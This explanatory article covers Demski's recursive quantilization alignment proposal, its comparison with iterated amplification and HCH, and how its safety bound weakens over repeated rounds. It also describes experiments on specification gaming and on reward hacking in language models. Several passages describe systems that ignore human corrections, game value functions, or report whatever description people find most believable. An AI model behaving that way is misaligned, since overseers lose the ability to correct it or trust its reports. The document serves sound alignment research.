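The second version tries to achieve both by applying the same feedback differently at different rounds. The first quantilizer applies it literally. If the managers mark down rotas that leave intensive care empty, it rules out QASs that propose them. The managers can also mark down any QAS that fails to penalize such rotas, and any QAS that tolerates that failure in others. Later rounds can interpret the feedback less literally, for example by working out that "weird" only meant "unusual", but the QASs that begin this reinterpretation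 have already passed the literal test.

This is a plausible answer to both failures of the UTAA version, provided all the feedback is available before the first round. In practice, people would discover many faults only by watching partly trained systems. By then the QASs have started to interpret feedback themselves, and they may assign a high probability to a new correction being a mistake. The system could then ignore corrections on the points where people most need to make them.

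Demski describes training as movement in two directions, towards more human feedback and towards more amplification. With very little feedback, further amplification produces nonsense. With a moderate amount of feedback, amplification may produce a capable system with harmful aims. With enough feedback, Demski hopes, amplification will lead to a good result every time. The trainers should therefore add a lot of feedback before they amplify much, but they don't know how much is enough. Demski suggests restarting the training after each correction. Demski also suggests training the system to aim for the result it would have reached if it had known everything from the start, but gives no method for this.

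### How the two schemes differ

| | Iterated amplification | Recursive quantilization |
|---|---|---|
| Where the person sits | In every amplification step, deciding how to use the model's answers | Outside the quantilizer, supplying its first inputs and giving feedback |
| Where answers come from | A person combines answers to smaller questions, with no need for a search | A quantilizer searches for better QASs, which then give the answers |
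| What limits capability | How well people can break problems down | Which improvements in reasoning people's standards allow, and whether the search finds them |
| Information people can't check | Off limits if people must understand every step | Usable if an approved way of reasoning allows it |

Demski presents the two approaches as compatible and doesn't claim that recursive quantilization is better overall. Imitative amplification keeps a person at the centre, which may make a system easier to align and correct. It may also be safer because it avoids search, and hard search is what makes a faulty value function dangerous. It can take feedback at every level, because people can train the model to answer questions about human values, about how to learn those values, and so on. But the answers only affect the result if the person asks for them and uses them.

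Demski thought the most important difference was that people who noticed systematic flaws in HCH's reasoning would have no systematic way to correct them. In recursive quantilization, they could give feedback against a flaw, and the QASs should learn to avoid it. If people decided that HCH was the ideal way to reason, recursive quantilization should end up approximating HCH, and Demski would count it as a failure if it couldn't.

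One commenter thought that HCH could already correct itself, as long as each person had enough time, the tree was deep enough and ordinary language could express everything that mattered. The people in the tree could ask how they ought to reason.

### Could it just be advice to the person in HCH?

Others raised a similar objection with Demski, arguing that if recursive quantilization describes a good way to improve reasoning, someone could explain it to the person in HCH, who could then follow it. For example, a manager might ask the tree for the best way to judge rotas, then for the best way to choose between such methods, and only then for a rota.

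Demski replied that the people in HCH aren't free to follow any advice they like. To keep the tree safe, they have to obey restrictions, such as not simulating an unrestricted search through a large set of hypotheses. Nobody has a full list of these restrictions, and each one may make the tree less capable.

Demski's main example is *inaccessible information*, Christiano's term for information a model may have but that people can't reliably train it to report. A model that predicts what Alice will say may have to keep track of what Alice is thinking. People can check the prediction against what Alice says, but they can't check a description of her thoughts. If they train the model to give one, it may learn to give whichever description they find most believable. A powerful model might also use concepts that no person has. HCH can't use such concepts, even with advice, because a person has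 to understand and carry out each step, so a less careful system could outperform it.

As a remedy, Christiano proposed learning the *human prior*, which roughly means learning what people would conclude from far more data than they could ever read. Demski did not understand how this would fit with HCH. The commenter who defended HCH thought the tree could do the same thing slowly, by reviewing all the evidence for every question. Recursive quantilization would instead train the QASs on large amounts of data from the start and allow any change that improves their reasoning.

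But recursive quantilization also has to exclude reasoning that people can't verify as safe, so it might lose the same information. Demski argues that this would happen only if no reasoning that people approve of could ever support using the information, even after many rounds of improvement. In that case, Demski concludes, no robustly aligned method could use it either. Shah, who doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, preferred this standard to the demand for learning at every level because it seemed more achievable.

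The argument applies only if every round works as intended. Even then, it gives recursive quantilization an advantage over HCH only if people can approve a way of reasoning without following each use of it. They sometimes can, as when a manager with good reason to trust a calculator doesn't redo its arithmetic by hand. But people understand arithmetic, and Demski gives no example of how they could come to approve reasoning that depends on concepts they don't have.

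## Does a quantilizer's safety guarantee survive repetition?

Demski ended *Recursive Quantilizers II* with reasons to suspect that quantilizers are the wrong starting point. The main one concerns the safety guarantee, which caps the risk of disaster at c/q for a single selection. Recursive quantilization makes many selections, each using the results of earlier ones. As the rounds continue, the bound on the total risk seems to weaken until it disappears.

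A commenter who shared this concern compared it to evolution. Organisms can't change themselves arbitrarily, which limits what can go wrong in any one generation. But over many generations, little limits where a species ends up, except that it may get stuck where every small change would make it less fit.

### How the risk adds up

Demski gave no figures, but an invented example shows how quickly the bound can fail. Suppose people supply a sound value function and safe distribution for the first round, with c = 0.01% and q = 1%. The first quantilizer then has at most a 1% chance of selecting a bad QAS, meaning one whose answers, value function or safe distribution would lead to disaster.

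Each later quantilizer takes its value function from one QAS and its safe distribution from another. Assume the worst, which is that one bad input always spoils the output. If each QAS has a probability p of being bad, the chance that at least one of the two is bad is at most 2p. Even when both are sound, the new selection adds a risk of its own, r = c/q = 1%. This gives:

p(next) ≤ 2p + r

If p starts at 0, the bound after K rounds is (2^K − 1)r. With r = 1%, it is 63% after six rounds and 127% after seven, which no longer constrains the probability.

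These figures are upper limits, and the real risk could be much lower. For instance, a bad value function might happen to select a sound QAS. But if bad inputs always spoil the output, a more exact calculation doesn't help much. A tree with six rounds contains 63 quantilizers, and all of them have to work. If each independently has a 99% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 53%. With seven rounds and 127 quantilizers, it is 28%.

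Demski suggested that the risk from each new round might fall so fast that the total stays negligible, however many rounds there are. For example, risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%. The risk might fall because each round will very probably improve the value functions and safe distributions available to the next. Better value functions could identify disasters that the previous round could only guard against by selecting less strictly. Demski did not see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

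Reducing the new risk is also not enough, because the risk inherited from earlier rounds keeps doubling. In the example, halving the new risk every round only delays the bound's failure from the seventh round to the eighth. Later rounds must also correct the errors they inherit. If a bad input spoils the output only one time in four, the inherited risk halves each round instead of doubling, and the total stays below 2%.

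| Round | Bound if bad inputs always spoil the output | Same, but the new risk halves each round | Bound if bad inputs spoil the output one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 15% | 10.6% | 1.88% |
| 6 | 63% | 42.7% | 1.97% |
| 7 | None | 85.3% | 1.98% |
| 8 | None | None | 1.99% |

If each round adds the same new risk, the total risk levels off only if bad inputs spoil the output less than half the time. Nobody has shown that recursive quantilization would meet this condition.

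### When good systems are rarer than bad ones

Demski also doubted that c would be small. Question-answering systems have no equivalent of a hospital's old rotas. If the scheme can produce highly capable systems, a randomly chosen one may well be dangerous.

The quantilizer has to select strictly enough to find a QAS that fits people's feedback well, because a poor fit would constrain its values too little. But for every QAS that fits well and leads to the values people want, there may be many that fit badly and lead to other, equally coherent values. Any of those outcomes would be a disaster, so c would be larger than q. Suppose one candidate in a million has the right values and ten in a million have coherent but wrong ones. To keep only the good candidates, q must be one in a million, so the bound c/q is 10, or 1,000%.

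A bound above 100% doesn't make disaster certain. The wrong candidates in Demski's argument fit the feedback badly, so an accurate value function would rank them low and the quantilizer would leave them out. But then the protection comes from the value function, and the quantilizer was used because nobody fully trusts that function.

Demski hopes that the process has a *basin of attraction*, a set of starting points that all lead to the same outcome. In the right basin, every safe distribution would offer enough good QASs, and every value function would contain the principles needed to correct random errors, so each round would improve on the last. But the first safe distribution has to put the process inside the basin with very high probability. Outside it, one badly chosen value function can select a bad QAS, which then supplies the inputs for further bad selections.

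In the comments, Demski acknowledged that both this scheme and iterated amplification might need to start from a very competent system. Building that system might already require a way to align superhuman intelligence, which would make the rest of the scheme unnecessary. Demski credited this criticism of iterated amplification to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Demski's proposed repairs

In a comment under the post, Demski suggested that the first safe distribution should produce only QASs close to an existing good one, rather than random neural networks. The quantilizer would then only have to improve a good system instead of finding one. Dangerous systems outnumbering good ones overall would no longer matter, as long as few small changes to a good system were disastrous.

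This requires starting with a good QAS, probably a large neural network, although people would find it easier to write the first value function and safe distribution as ordinary code. It also requires a measure of closeness under which close systems are safe. Similar code isn't enough, because a tiny edit could reverse the value function and rank the worst rotas first. Comparing the systems' answers would catch that edit, but it makes nearby systems harder to generate.

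Changing even one answer can lead to disaster later. For example, a QAS might keep its value function almost intact but alter it to prefer successors whose value functions are reversed. To guard against this, the designers could also compare the answers of each system's successors, and of their successors in turn. Each extra comparison makes disaster less likely but sampling much harder. Demski left open which measure of closeness would let the quantilizer select strictly enough to be useful.

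Another repair is to require each round to improve on the current system and all earlier ones, and to stop the process when a round can't. This is stricter than keeping the top half of the candidates, because the current system may already rank near the top. Demski considered requiring improvement in several respects at once, such as the answers to example questions, the safety of the system's reasoning, and the quality of its value function and safe distribution. Each added requirement makes the process more likely to stop before it has produced anything very capable.

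Demski thought it particularly important that the risk of disaster fall each round, perhaps by half, but had not worked out whether halving would be enough. If this means halving the total risk, it would solve the problem in the example. That condition is demanding, because a total risk of 1% would have to fall to 0.5% even after adding the new round's risk and any risk carried over from the inputs.

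The process would also have to measure that risk. In Demski's proposal, earlier QASs estimate it, so the first one must be good at recognizing disasters, and its successors must keep that ability. One bad estimate could cause a disaster. Goodhart's law also applies, since a search for systems with a low estimated risk may find systems whose risk is higher than estimated.

Even if these repairs worked, Demski had other doubts about quantilizers:

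- **Consistency between rounds.** Each round rebuilds its picture of good reasoning from the principles of the previous round, and nothing guarantees that the successive pictures fit together. The system might be open to a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. For example, it might pay to replace one rota with another and, a round later, pay to change back.
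- **Partial knowledge.** A quantilizer selects one QAS, which has to cover everything. It has no natural way to combine a system that understands night staffing with one that understands infection control.
- **Beliefs about the world.** Quantilizers put the search for high-scoring options at the centre. This makes it hard to see how the system forms a picture of the world and updates it on new information.

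Demski thought there was still some hope for quantilizers, but wanted to look in other directions.

### How much protection does one round give?

A LessWrong contributor criticized even a single round of quantilizing in November 2021, arguing that a quantilizer is essentially the same as an optimizer with a limited amount of output. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so ten bits can pick out one option in 1,024. A quantilizer corresponds to an optimizer with about log₂(1/q) bits of output, or about 6.6 bits for q = 1%.

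The argument is that if options are computer programs and short programs are more likely, any strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability of roughly 1 in 2^n or more. A quantilizer with q near 1 in 2^n will therefore score at least as well as the best such strategy. Conversely, an optimizer could use a fixed list of randomly generated strategies. About one in every 2^n of them is in the top 1 in 2^n, so the optimizer can name one by its position in the list, which takes n bits plus a small constant.

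The contributor concluded that quantilizers had failed, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were dissatisfied with the idea. This conclusion goes too far, because the equivalence concerns how well the two systems score, not how dangerous they are. A limited optimizer will always choose a disastrous option if that option scores best among those it can express, whereas a quantilizer with a good safe distribution will rarely choose it.

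Repeated selection quickly becomes strict. If each of ten rounds kept the top 1% of the previous round's output, together they would provide about 66 bits of selection, enough to pick out one option in 10^20. The bound on the risk would be c/q after one round and c/q² after two. With c = 0.01% and q = 1%, it would rise from 1% to 100%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives a better guarantee than the alternatives. Carey divides the true value of an option into the part that the value function measures and a hidden part that it misses. The safe distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the average hidden loss in these is at most k. The best choice depends on how large the hidden part can be:

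- If hidden losses can be any size but hidden benefits are limited, quantilizing gives the best guarantee.
- If hidden benefits can be any size but losses are limited, either maximizing the value function or simply imitating people gives the best guarantee.
- If both can be any size, only imitation has a guarantee.

When there are no hidden benefits, quantilizing can raise the limit on the average hidden loss from k to k/q. It then has a better guarantee than imitation only if it raises the average score by more than k/q − k. If k is one point, the gain must exceed 9 points at q = 10% and 99 points at q = 1%. The demonstrations must also be good enough to show whatever the value function leaves out.

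These conditions are hard to meet in the recursive scheme, because choosing a system that will choose later systems could do great hidden good as well as great hidden harm. Carey found that only imitation has a guarantee in this case.

### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer tasks in which the value function rewarded something other than the real goal. For each q, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the highest-scoring human attempts, then compared it with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the value function.

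| Task | What the value function rewarded | Real goal | Human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | Being far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Leaning forward | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | The game's score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

In all three tasks, the reinforcement learner scored well on the value function and badly on the real goal. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learner on every task.

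In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 1% did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger values of q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, because the hidden part of the value could only be negative there.

Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while the experiments trained approximate ones from limited samples. For example, the top 1% of the Video Pinball games is only about four games. The experiments support the view that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a bad value function, but they are only weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

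### Recent tests on language models

Nobody appears to have tested recursive quantilization itself, but more recent work has tested related ways of limiting optimization in language models. One is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If each answer has probability c of being disastrous, the returned answer is disastrous with probability at most n × c, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

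In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under common conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as n grows. Researchers usually see quality rise and then fall, even though the score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues also give a method for finding the turning point. The result supports the case for mild optimization, but it also makes the choice of n, or of q, critical, and Demski had no method for setting q.

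The closest test of repeated rounds is Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one model to predict people's preferences and then trains a language model to score well on those predictions, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues repeated this process four times, each time collecting new preferences on the latest model's answers. A larger model stood in for the human judges, so the researchers could measure how far the learned score departed from the true one.

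The gap between the two scores narrowed over the rounds, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. The most reliable method pooled all the feedback and restarted the language model from its original version every round. When training continued from the previous round's model, that model's errors carried over. With one such method, the model over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover in the next two.

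These results fit the concern about inherited errors, and they support Demski's suggestion of restarting training with all the feedback in place. But Wolf and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than quantilizers, and their judge applied the same true standard in every round. In recursive quantilization, the value functions for later rounds would come from systems selected in earlier rounds, so an early mistake could also change the standard used to find mistakes later.
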